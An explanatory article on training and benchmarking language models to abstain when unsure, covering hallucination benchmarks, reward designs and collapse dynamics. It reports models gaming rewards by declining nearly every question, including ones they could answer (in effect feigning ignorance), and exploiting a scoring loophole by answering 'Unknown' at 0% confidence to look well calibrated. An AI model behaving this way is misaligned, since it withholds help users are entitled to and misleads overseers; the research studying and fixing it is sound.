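The best net score on the original test rose from 5 to 44 in less than a year. In Jackson and colleagues' final results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Most of the improvement in Anthropic's models came from greater knowledge. Compared with Claude 4.1 Opus, Fable 5.1's share of right answers was 31 percentage points higher, while its share of wrong answers was only 7 points lower. Fable 5.1 also declined far less often, so it had a higher hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't get right. The rate was about 73% for Fable 5.1 and 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus.

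A change of grader may explain some of the gain of almost 40 points, but only a little. Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grading models for its Intelligence Index, a combined score that includes this test, and reported slightly higher scores as a result.

Version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000 by removing those that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis warns that most models score lower on it for that reason. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Since Argon is not among the top three on net score, its accuracy can't be much above 48%, so it must have declined or only partly answered at least about half the questions.

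Larger models have more factual knowledge, but Jackson and colleagues found that they don't consistently have lower hallucination rates, so greater size didn't reliably make them better at declining when they should. This agrees with the AbstentionBench result, although the two tests measure different things.

### The model that declined almost everything

MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only a billion parameters from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, had the lowest hallucination rate on the original test, at 1%. The next lowest was 12%. MiniCPM5-1B achieved its low rate by declining nearly every question. Its net score of −1 means that it answered at most about 1% of them correctly.

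One user on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, called the model "almost the ideal Database/Knowledge Retrieval Engine" and wondered why OpenBMB hadn't advertised the result. Someone replied that many of the questions were too hard for a model of that size.

Declining was probably the right policy for MiniCPM5-1B. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports that similar-sized models scored between −70 and −89. A model that scored −89 can't have answered more than about 5% of the questions correctly. If MiniCPM5-1B would have done as badly as that, declining every question was better than answering every question, even if each wrong answer lost only a tenth of what a right one gained.

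Artificial Analysis calls this the "more honest posture", but the score can't show that the model judged its own knowledge. A model that had learned to decline anything that looks like a difficult exam question would get the same score. To tell the two apart, a tester would have to include questions the model can answer and see whether it still declines. AA-Omniscience has very few questions that a model this small can answer.

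OpenBMB's larger MiniCPM5-2B attempted 29% of the questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It answered 8% of all questions correctly and about 20% incorrectly, for a net score of −12. It is clearly more knowledgeable than the smaller model but ranks below it because it attempted more questions.

Artificial Analysis uses accuracy and the hallucination rate in its overall Intelligence Index instead of the net score. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives up to 10 of the index's 100 points for accuracy and up to 5 for avoiding hallucination. A program that declined every question would earn 5 points, all for avoiding hallucination. Based on its November 2025 figures, GPT-5 would earn slightly less, about 4.9 points in total. Gemini 4 Carbon would earn about 10.3.

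### Whether the model could have answered

Gemini 4 Carbon declined or partly answered about 37% of the questions on version 1.1. It may have lacked the answers, or it may have had many of them and abstained too often. Getting a quarter of those questions right would have matched Fable 5.1's accuracy, so Fable's higher accuracy doesn't prove that it has more knowledge. But answering them all at that rate would have cut Carbon's net score from 54 to about 35, because of the wrong answers. If Carbon would have got three quarters right, abstaining lowered its score by about 18 points. The published figures fit both possibilities, and a forced-answer check would distinguish them.

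Similarly, AbstentionBench's precision figure shows when models abstain on answerable questions, but not whether they would have answered them correctly.

The medical benchmark comes closer, because models had to answer the same complete questions with and without an option to abstain. Qwen 2.5 7B got 54% right when it had to choose an answer. With the option, it abstained on 38% and got 38% right. Its share of right answers therefore fell by 16 points, which suggests that it would have got about 42% of the declined questions right. It was right on 62% of the questions it answered, so it had some ability to identify questions it was likely to get wrong.

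Whether the model declined too often depends on the stakes. Declining those questions as a group is better than answering them if a wrong answer loses more than about 0.7 points for every point a right one gains. Medicine easily meets that condition, but the average may include some questions that the model would almost always have got right. The estimate also assumes that the option to abstain didn't change the model's other answers. It may have, since GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 82% to 80% when it was given that option, even though it never abstained.

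## Training experiments: paying a model to say "I don't know"

A developer who wants a model to decline when it is unsure can state a penalty for errors in the prompt or build one into training. Prompting has had mixed results. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models of the time that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points, but the models still typically declined to answer fewer than 1% of questions.

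Training changes the model itself, so the model could learn to abstain without being given the stakes each time. In some experiments, models learned to decline mostly questions they would have answered wrong, but in others they learned to decline every question, including those they could answer. The main results come from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models.

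### Fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels

Early methods taught models to abstain by training them on examples. In R-Tuning (2024), the developer identifies which training questions the model gets wrong, then trains it to express doubt about those and to answer the rest. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a version of R-Tuning to compare with their own method. They sampled 256 answers to each question, and if none was right, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know".

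These labels describe what the model knew when the developer tested it, so they become outdated as training changes what it knows. The habit of abstaining can also spread to other subjects. After Wei and colleagues trained their R-Tuning model on factual questions, it declined 91% of school maths problems and got 2% right. Before that training, the model had got 83% right and 16% wrong. Answering all the problems would therefore have scored better than declining them all at any error penalty below about 5.

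### Comparing a group of replies

Newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Most of the experiments below use a form called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model replies to the same question several times, and each reply gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

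The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary within the group. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every reply earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation.

A second term, the KL penalty, is meant to keep training from changing the model's behaviour too much. The further the model's replies drift from those of the original model, the more the penalty subtracts from the training score.

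A common reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Suppose a model gives three wrong answers and one "I don't know". All four replies earn −1, so none has an advantage. If one of the answers had been right, the other three replies, including the "I don't know", would have scored below average. This binary reward can therefore make abstention less likely but never more likely. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, abstention quickly fell almost to zero.

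Their method, TruthRL, changes the reward for an abstention from −1 to 0, which amounts to an error penalty of 1. In the group with three wrong answers, the average reward is now −0.75, so the "I don't know" scores above average and becomes more likely. If right answers outnumber wrong ones, the average is above zero and the "I don't know" becomes less likely. The reward favours answering when the model is right more than half the time, as Chow's rule requires.

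The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model received documents to help it answer.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The last two rows allow a rough forced-answer check, because the model trained with the binary reward answered nearly everything. TruthRL's abstention rate was 23.8 percentage points higher, its wrong-answer rate was 20.1 points lower, and its right-answer rate was 3.7 points lower. If the two models have about the same knowledge, only about 16% of the extra abstentions replaced a right answer, so declining those questions as a group was correct at a threshold of 50%.

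Wei and colleagues also looked at questions that almost no method answered correctly. TruthRL declined 84.5% of them and got the other 15.5% wrong, while the model trained with the binary reward got nearly all of them wrong. This is good evidence that TruthRL can recognize hard questions. But almost every abstention on such questions is warranted, so the result can't show whether the model abstains too often. The school maths problems test that better. TruthRL declined only 2.7% of them and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training.

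### Raising the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues varied the error penalty L in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles in which the model has to work out which people always lie and which always tell the truth. With no penalty, it answered nearly everything and got about 15% wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong, and declined to answer roughly 5–15% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

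At a penalty of 10, the model was declining 97% of the easy puzzles by about step 80 of training, but only 10% by step 300. At a penalty of 20, it ended up declining everything.

A second experiment used difficult maths problems and a model with 4 billion parameters. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of the problems and raised abstention from almost nothing to 34%. Right answers must therefore have fallen from about 88% to 63%, so roughly three in four abstentions replaced a right answer. At a penalty of 10, abstaining still improved the total score. For every 100 problems, the model lost about 26 points from right answers but avoided about 87 points in penalties. At a penalty of 2, it would have avoided only about 17 points, fewer than it lost, so the same abstentions would have been unwarranted as a group.

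Even a model trained with a low penalty for wrong answers can be too cautious, declining puzzles it could usually solve on another attempt. The puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 got 77.5% of the puzzles right and declined 19.5%. Mohamadi and colleagues then gave it up to 64 attempts in all at each declined puzzle and accepted its first definite answer. With the retries, it got 92.5% right and declined 0.5%. About 79% of the new answers were right, and at this penalty answering scores better on average than declining whenever more than 50% of answers are right.

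The researchers had to train a separate model for each penalty to make abstention vary much with the penalty. When they trained a single model on all the penalties and stated the current one in the prompt, its abstention rate on the maths problems varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models.

### Half credit for giving up

A developer can reward abstentions directly instead of penalizing errors. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *BAPO* on models that search for information in several steps. They had found that training one such model only to give correct answers raised its accuracy from 41% to 51%, but reduced the share of questions to which it said "I don't know" from 19% to less than 4%.

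In a preliminary experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model earned half a point for saying "I don't know", but only if none of the replies in the group was right. This condition was meant to limit the credit to questions beyond the model's ability. Instead, the model learned to say "I don't know" to difficult questions without trying to solve them, and its accuracy improved less than with the ordinary reward.

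This is unsurprising, because a model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly early in training earns about 0.1 points on average by trying and can earn nearly half a point by giving up. Giving up also makes the condition easier to meet, since a question is more likely to look impossible for the model when fewer replies attempt it. If all eight replies in a group are real attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 57%, but if only two are, it is 19%.

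Liu and colleagues' full method, BAPO, lets the model learn what it can do before it learns when to abstain. Early in training, it withholds the half credit for abstaining unless abstention falls below 5%. It introduces the credit once accuracy stops improving, but still withholds it on questions where the model's replies vary a lot.

### How a model falls silent

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) explains mathematically how a sensible penalty can train a model to decline everything. In one simulation, the model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the other half. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5 points, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%. The best policy is to answer the easy half, for an average gain of 0.45 points per question, and decline the hard half,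 where answering loses an average of 3.4.

Training reaches its policy in small steps. Let P be the probability that the model answers a question, and v the log-odds of answering, ln(P/(1 − P)). In the simplest case, each step changes v in proportion to

P(1 − P) × [m − β(v − v₀)],

where m is the expected score for answering, v₀ is the value of v before training and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The first term in the brackets is the reward signal. The second is the restoring force, which pulls the model back towards where it started.

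Both terms are multiplied by P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers one time in 10,000. The reward signal fades because a model that rarely answers produces few answers to reward. The restoring force fades because the KL penalty is an average over the model's current replies, so it gives little weight to replies the model has stopped producing.

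The KL penalty therefore does little to stop a model from abstaining on every question. For a model that answered 88% of questions before training, the KL divergence for abstaining on all of them is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With β at 0.001, a typical value, that subtracts only about 0.002 points per question, whereas answering everything in the example loses an average of about 1.5. A penalty that measured the divergence in the opposite direction would grow without limit as the model approached total abstention, but standard training doesn't use that version.

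The fading forces don't explain why the model would stop answering easy questions, for which m is positive. For that, Che and colleagues' theory needs three conditions:

- Answering everything loses points on average, because the model's overall accuracy is below the threshold. In the example, overall accuracy is 55% and the threshold is 82%. With a penalty of 1 the threshold would be 50%, and the model would not collapse.
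- The questions share part of the mechanism that decides whether to answer, so losses on hard questions also make the model less likely to answer easy ones. If the model could adjust each question separately, it would end up close to Chow's rule.
- The model chooses whether to abstain during training. If it always had to answer, and someone withheld its unsure answers afterwards, it could not learn to be silent.

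As the model stops answering questions, its average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so a developer who tracks only average reward will see steady improvement. In a simulation of this example, the model trained with the penalty answered none of the questions, although the best policy was to answer 47% of them.

### How group comparison can erase the penalty

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a further problem once answers become rare. Suppose a group of eight replies contains seven abstentions and one answer, and the penalty is still 4.5. If the answer is right, it is 0.875 points above the average and the standard deviation is 0.33, so its advantage is +2.65. If it is wrong, it is 3.94 points below the average and the standard deviation is 1.49, so its advantage is −2.65. A wrong answer therefore counts no more than a right one.

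The effective penalty is now 1 instead of 4.5, so the threshold for answering falls from 82% to 50%. Answering a question the model would get right 60% of the time has an expected score of −1.2 under the intended penalty, yet training makes the model more likely to answer it. This happens only when a group typically contains fewer than one answer. With more answers per group, the intended penalty takes effect again and makes answering less likely. For questions between the two thresholds, the model settles at roughly one answer per group, so group size determines how often it abstains.

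When every reply in a group earns the same reward, some developers discard the group and sample a new one. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't prevent the collapse, because the reward's expected effect per sampled reply stays the same.

### Silence on questions the model could answer

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of easy and hard trivia questions. The model had to begin each reply with one word to answer or another to refuse, which let the researchers read off its exact probability of answering. They left the division out of the group comparison to rule out the erased penalty as the cause of any collapse.

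In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering on 500 easy questions kept out of training fell from 100% to below 1% within ten steps, and to about 1 in 50,000 or less by step 8,000. When the researchers made the model answer, it was right 94–97% of the time throughout. This is the clearest forced-answer check in these experiments, because it used the same questions and had the model answer each of them 256 times. The model had not forgotten the answers, so if it had worded its refusals as "I don't know", it would have been feigning ignorance.

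In a control experiment, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else the same. The model kept answering the easy ones, so the losses on hard questions had caused the abstention. The reward signal and the restoring force were also both practically zero at the end of training, as the theory predicted.

In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering almost entirely within ten steps, but unlike the others, it recovered. For about 6,000 steps it answered the easy questions roughly once in 10,000 tries. By the end, its median probability of answering was back at 100%, though the average was only 65%. The theory allows for such a recovery but predicts that it may take extremely long.

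Che and colleagues chose the training questions so that answering everything would lose points. They did not test models that refuse in their own words. The experiment shows that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

### The critical penalty

A developer can estimate in advance how large a penalty is too large. If a model's overall accuracy is p, answering everything earns p − (1 − p)L per question on average, which is zero when L = p/(1 − p). In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested this prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B with school maths problems. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so its critical penalty was 2.34.

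At a quarter of the critical penalty, the trained models abstained on 1% and 3% of new problems. At four times the critical penalty, both models ended up abstaining at least 99% of the time and declined every problem they had solved in all eight attempts before training. These runs lasted only 100 steps, so longer training might still produce a late recovery like the one Che and colleagues saw.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a second test, although the study wasn't designed to examine a critical penalty. The researchers trained two small models on medical exam questions with +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an abstention reward r between −0.5 and 0.3. With these rewards, the answering threshold is (1 + r)/2. The table combines their results with those for the maths problems.

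| Model | Accuracy before training | Answering threshold | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B, medical questions | 47% | 25% | 0% |
| | | 37.5% | 7% |
| | | 50% | 78% |
| | | 65% | 100% |
| Qwen 4B, medical questions | 67.5% | 25% | 0% |
| | | 37.5% | 6.5% |
| | | 50% | 16% |
| | | 65% | 41% |
| Qwen 1.5B, maths problems | 70% | 37% | 1–3% |
| | | 65% | 3% |
| | | 75% | 6% |
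| | | 90% | 99% or more |

The abstention rate of IBM's Granite rose from 7% to 78% as the threshold passed the model's accuracy. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose accuracy the threshold never exceeded, continued to answer most questions. Jha and colleagues attribute the difference to larger models being more robust, but the first of Che and colleagues' conditions would explain it equally well. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

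The one exception is the maths run with a threshold of 75%. The model started below the threshold, at 70%, but kept answering 94% of the problems. Bottman and Oblomkov describe such a run as a race between learning to give up and learning to do the task better. Here, the model's accuracy on the training problems it answered passed 75% within 40 steps, so answering began to earn more reward than abstaining before the model stopped answering. In the run at four times the critical penalty, the model needed about 90% accuracy but reached only 77–80% before it stopped answering.

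The model in the 75% run was somewhat selective. It declined 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and 1% of the others. But in the runs below the critical penalty, models still answered most of the problems on which their chance of success had been below the threshold. Models tended to answer nearly everything or nearly nothing instead of applying the threshold to each problem.

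### A small change in the reward

Zhang and colleagues tested whether raising the abstention reward makes a model gradually more cautious, as intended. They trained separate versions of Qwen2.5-7B with TruthRL's method on three sets of factual questions. With an abstention reward of −1, the same as for a wrong answer, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly. Raising the reward to −0.75, −0.5 and 0 made little further difference.

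As the reward rises from −0.5 to 0.5, the threshold rises from 25% to 75%. Coverage fell from 52% to 47% on one set of questions and from 74% to 73% on another, but rose from 19% to 23% on the third.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributes to the jump. Suppose a group has five replies, four of them wrong, with a reward of −1 each, and one "I don't know". With an abstention reward of −0.9, the "I don't know" is 0.08 points above the average, and the standard deviation is 0.04. With an abstention reward of 0, it is 0.8 points above the average, and the standard deviation is 0.4. Its advantage is 2 in both cases, so in groups without a right answer, any abstention reward above −1 has the same effect.

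The jump doesn't fit the first of Che and colleagues' conditions. A reward of −0.9 puts the threshold at only 5%, and the models were right far more often than that. They also kept answering a substantial share of the questions. But many of their abstentions were probably unwarranted at that reward. In a related test with a reward of 0, the starting model had correctly answered about 16% of the questions that TruthRL declined. If the share was similar at −0.9, where coverage was in the same range, the models were declining questions that were well worth answering at a threshold of 5%.

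Wei and colleagues had found a steadier response. Llama's abstention rate was 15% with an abstention reward of −0.5, 24% with a reward of 0, and 34% with a reward of 0.5. Their model could consult documents, whereas Zhang and colleagues' models answered from memory. Documents make a group more likely to contain a right answer, and when it does, the size of the abstention reward still matters after the division.

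### Why some training runs succeed

Che and colleagues argue that their theory is compatible with TruthRL's success. TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, which the division leaves unchanged even when answers are rare. They also think TruthRL's training questions may not meet the first condition. Before training, Llama gave more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG when it had documents, which supports this.

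Results for Qwen2.5-7B without documents are harder to explain. It began with 31% right and 48% wrong, so answering everything would have lost points, but after TruthRL's training it still answered a third of the questions. A model that would lose points by answering everything at the start therefore doesn't always learn to stop answering. The model may have been able to treat easy and hard questions separately, or it may have improved fast enough to gain points from answering before it learned to abstain on everything.

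The Reinforced Hesitation results fit the critical penalty better. The puzzle model trained without a penalty reached 84% accuracy, which corresponds to a critical penalty of about 5.3. The models trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 learned to answer selectively. The model with a penalty of 10 almost stopped answering before it recovered, and the one with a penalty of 20 never recovered.

### Proposed remedies

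Two methods from 2026, UCPO and TIAR, replace the fixed treatment of abstentions with one that adapts during training. TIAR bases the reward for abstaining on how often the model's sampled answers are right. Bottman and Oblomkov explain that TIAR adds this reward after the division, so it doesn't affect the group's average or standard deviation. UCPO also calculates the advantage of an abstention separately, and it ignores groups that don't contain both a right and a wrong answer. Ignoring those groups removes the push towards abstaining when every answer in a group is wrong, but a model that has stopped answering gets no signal to start again.

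Zhang and colleagues doubt that either method can fully solve the problem, given Che and colleagues' finding that the reward signal and the restoring force vanish together. They tested UCPO on three models and three sets of questions, and on average 32% of the trained models' answers were wrong. When they withheld the untrained models' least certain answers to match the trained models' coverage, 25% of the remaining answers were wrong. On one set of questions about obscure facts, Qwen3-8B trained with UCPO answered 41% and got 72% of those wrong, so although it did not decline every question, it answered many that it should have declined.

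Che and colleagues did not test TIAR, and the theoretical objection to it is weaker. Their proof rules out repairs that only discard and resample groups. TIAR calculates the advantage differently, and the proof leaves open whether that could work.

Another approach is to start with a mild penalty and raise it later. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, developers of a method called KARL found that a fixed reward for abstaining made the model too cautious early on and kept it that way, so they let the model explore first and calibrated its abstentions afterwards. Bottman and Oblomkov propose tightening the reward only once the model's accuracy exceeds the new threshold.

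They tested this on a logic task in which the model could take a guaranteed reward for an unproved claim or try for a larger one by proving the opposite. In three runs that began with a lenient phase, the model still chose the honest verdict at least 67% of the time after the scoring became harsher. In three runs with the harsher scoring from the start, that rate fell to 4–15% and recovered to 20–47% by the end. The guaranteed reward plays the same role as "I don't know" in abstention training, but the researchers have not yet tried the schedule on abstention itself.

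Che and colleagues' remedy is to remove abstention from training. They have the model answer every question and report its confidence, and they leave the decision to withhold an answer until the model is in use.

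## Training experiments: report confidence first, decide later

Che and colleagues propose that a model answer every question and report its confidence. Whoever deploys the model can then choose a confidence cut-off, and a simple program withholds any answer that falls below it. A hospital might set the cut-off at 95% and a quiz app at 50%, and both could use the same model. For this to work, training has to reward the model for stating its true chance of being right.

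### Scores that reward honest confidence

A proper scoring rule is a score for stated confidence whose expected value is highest when the confidence is the true probability. The two best-known examples are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Let q be the stated confidence, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Written so that higher is better, they are:

Brier score = −(q − y)²

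logarithmic score = ln q for a right answer, ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 90% confidence, its Brier score is −0.01 when it is right and −0.81 when it is wrong, for an average of −0.25. If it states 70%, the two scores are −0.09 and −0.49, and the average improves to −0.21.

| Stated confidence (true chance 70%) | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
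|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | −0.30 | Minus infinity |

If p is the model's true chance of being right and q is its stated confidence, its average Brier score is −p(1 − p) − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, so the model scores best by stating its true chance of being right. Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the model instead lost the absolute difference between q and the outcome y (1 if right, 0 if wrong), then with a 70% chance of being right it would lose 0.42 points on average by stating 70% but only 0.30 by stating 100%, so training would make it overconfident.

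The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer given at 99% confidence loses 4.6 points under the logarithmic score and 0.98 under the Brier score.

### Full marks for "Unknown"

Both scores have a loophole. The first term of the average Brier score, −p(1 − p), is zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model can seldom guarantee a right answer, but if the grader counts "Unknown" as wrong, the model can always get the highest possible score by replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0%, because that confidence is perfectly accurate. An honest attempt with a 70% chance of success loses an average of 0.21 points.

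*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that models learn to exploit this. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on difficult maths problems, using a different reward in each run.

| Reward | Abstained | Right |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.1% | 32.7% |
| Logarithmic score alone | 99.9% | 0.1% |
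| Brier score alone | 98.8% | 0.6% |
| Modified score | 0.2% | 74.2% |

These abstention rates come from a single language model judge. With a second judge, the rates for the logarithmic and Brier scores were 98.6% and 97.6%. After training with the Brier score, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on average, so a tester who looked only at calibration would have rated this useless model excellent.

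The modified score gives q, the model's stated confidence, for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. This formula follows from the error penalties in Chow's rule, where an answering threshold of t corresponds to a penalty of t/(1 − t). It averages the score the same answer would get under every threshold from 0% to 100%. A model that states 70% in effect answers at every threshold up to 70% and declines at the higher ones. If it is right, it earns 1 point at 70% of the thresholds, for an average of 0.7. If it is wrong, it incurs the penalty at each of those thresholds, for an average of 0.7 + ln 0.3, or about −0.50.

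An honest attempt with a 70% chance of success therefore earns 0.34 points on average, while answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence counts as declining at every threshold and earns nothing. Tan and colleagues prove that even if a developer gives some thresholds more weight than others, the model still gains nothing by misstating its confidence or by being wrong on purpose.

The modified score removes the reward for giving up but doesn't always stop models from abstaining. In a second experiment, the same model answered questions that require combining facts from several passages, but the researchers removed one or both of the necessary passages from about two-thirds of the questions. After training with either the Brier or the logarithmic score, the model abstained on about 95% of all questions. With the modified score, it abstained on 13%, the same as before training. It declined 0.8% of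 the questions that still had all their evidence and 26% of those that had none. It had little reason to guess without evidence, since a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only about 0.005 points when the model reports its confidence honestly.

### Adding a reward for correct answers

A simpler way to close the loophole is to add a point for each right answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) calls this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If the model states confidence q, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². A model that honestly reports its chance p of being right earns p² on average, so it earns more when its answer is more likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 points on average, and a deliberate non-answer earns 0.

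The relative size of the two rewards affects when a model abstains. If the Brier score counts double, an honest model earns p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%, so "Unknown" earns a higher reward on every question the model would probably get wrong. Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way on the questions with missing passages. Its accuracy was 53% on questions with all their evidence and 10% on those with none, compared with 63% and 21% for a model trained only to be right. In eight attempts at one question, it gave up six times with a confidence of 0% and answered "Hog" twice, with confidences of 60% and 70%.

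The doubled Brier score thus pushes the model towards Chow's rule with a fixed threshold of 50%. This may suit a deployer who wants that threshold, but one who wants a lower threshold can't recover the model's less certain guesses, because the model no longer produces them.

Adding a point for correctness to the logarithmic score doesn't fully close the loophole either. With equal weights, giving up scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. A larger reward for correctness lowers that threshold, but never to zero, because the logarithmic score has no lower limit.

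Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, also using multi-passage questions with some of the evidence removed. The RLCR model answered 62.1% correctly, compared with 63.0% for a version trained only to be correct. The table compares RLCR's confidence with three ways of getting confidence from the other version. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so assigning confidence at random would score about 50%.

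| Source of confidence | Calibration error, training task | Ranking, training task | Calibration error, six other tasks | Ranking, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to be right, confidence stated | 37 | 50% | 46 | 50% |
| Same model, probability of the answer's words | 36 | 72% | 42 | 60% |
| Same model, second model trained to judge it | 7 | 66% | 24 | 58% |
| RLCR, confidence stated | 3 | 69% | 21 | 68% |

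For deciding which answers to withhold, how well confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones matters more than the headline fall in calibration error from 37 to 3. A model that stated 62% confidence for every question would be almost perfectly calibrated here, but its scores wouldn't help the deployer choose which answers to withhold. On the training task, RLCR's confidence scores ranked answers slightly worse than the probability of the answer's words did. Those probabilities were far too high, but a deployer with some graded answers could correct for that by raising the cut-off.

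RLCR had a clearer advantage on the six other tasks, which included trivia, maths and science. Its accuracy there was also slightly higher, at 56% compared with 54%. But a gap of 21 points is still large for anyone who wants to take a 90% cut-off literally. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

### Why correctness should carry more weight

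Che and colleagues argue that correctness should count for more than the Brier score. If a right answer earns α points and the Brier score is subtracted as a penalty, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being right earns (α − 1)p + p² on average. With α = 1, as in RLCR, improving from a 0% to a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.0025 points. With α = 2, it is worth 0.0525, or 21 times as much. When α = 1, the incentive to improve disappears as p approaches zero, so a model could get stuck giving wrong answers with zero confidence on the hardest questions.

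Tan and colleagues classify equal weights as safe because a real attempt never earns less than giving up. This is compatible with Che and colleagues' argument that the attempt may not earn enough more. The evidence on whether this matters in practice is mixed. With equal weights, Qwen 3 abstained on 25% of the questions left with no evidence, compared with 6% when only correctness counted. But a small Gemma model trained with equal weights abstained on only 3%.

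Che and colleagues tested α = 2 on the mix of easy and hard trivia on which models trained with a penalty had stopped answering. Across three runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of easy questions whose confidence passed the cut-off rose from 47% to about 80%, while accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model, 98% passed and accuracy reached 94%.

These models didn't stop answering, because a model that always answers keeps getting feedback. If a model gives 1% confidence to an answer that is right 90% of the time, the Brier score still pushes that confidence up strongly.

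The small model still withheld answers to about a fifth of the easy questions, although it could answer more than 90% of them correctly. Che and colleagues attribute this to how they measured confidence. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, rather than asking the model to state a number. The experiment therefore supports training without an option to abstain, but doesn't show that a model trained this way would state its confidence accurately in words.

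### Training for accuracy, then choosing what to withhold

In TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select), Zhang and colleagues leave confidence out of the main training and train the model only to give right answers. A separate estimator then rates each answer, and the system withholds those rated below a cut-off.

They arrived at this design by asking why TruthRL, which trains a model to abstain, outperforms a cut-off applied to the original model. When both systems have the same coverage, c, the risk splits exactly into two effects:

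risk = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c.

Here r₀ is the share of questions the original model gets wrong when it answers everything. A measures how much the answers improve. It is the number of errors the new system corrects minus the number it introduces, divided by the number of answers it gives. D measures how well the system selects which questions to withhold. It is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. In the earlier example of two systems with a risk of 17.5%, the one that kept the model's answers had an A of 0 and a D of 80%, while the one with extra training had an A of 5% and a D of 60%.

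Averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions, TruthRL's D was 84.3%. A cut-off on semantic entropy, which is measured by sampling ten more answers to each question and checking how much their meanings vary, did about as well, at 84.6%. A cut-off on the average probability of the answer's words reached only 59.5%, so comparing TruthRL with that method alone would overstate how well it chooses what to withhold. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from A, which averaged 5.1 percentage points, so training the models to abstain had mainly made them better at answering.

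Ordinary accuracy training should then provide the same benefit. TAPS tests this with Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. The table shows average risk at matched coverage. In the last two columns, a probe estimates confidence.

| Abstention training method | Its own risk | Original model with a cut-off | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
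| TruthRL, average of three abstention rewards | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Like UCPO, R-Tuning did worse than a cut-off on the original model. TAPS had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, but its advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where its risk was 5 points lower. On the other two models, its risk averaged 0.3 points higher. With semantic entropy instead of a probe, its overall advantage shrank to 0.2 points. TAPS therefore seems to match TruthRL rather than beat it, but it does so without fixing the coverage in advance.

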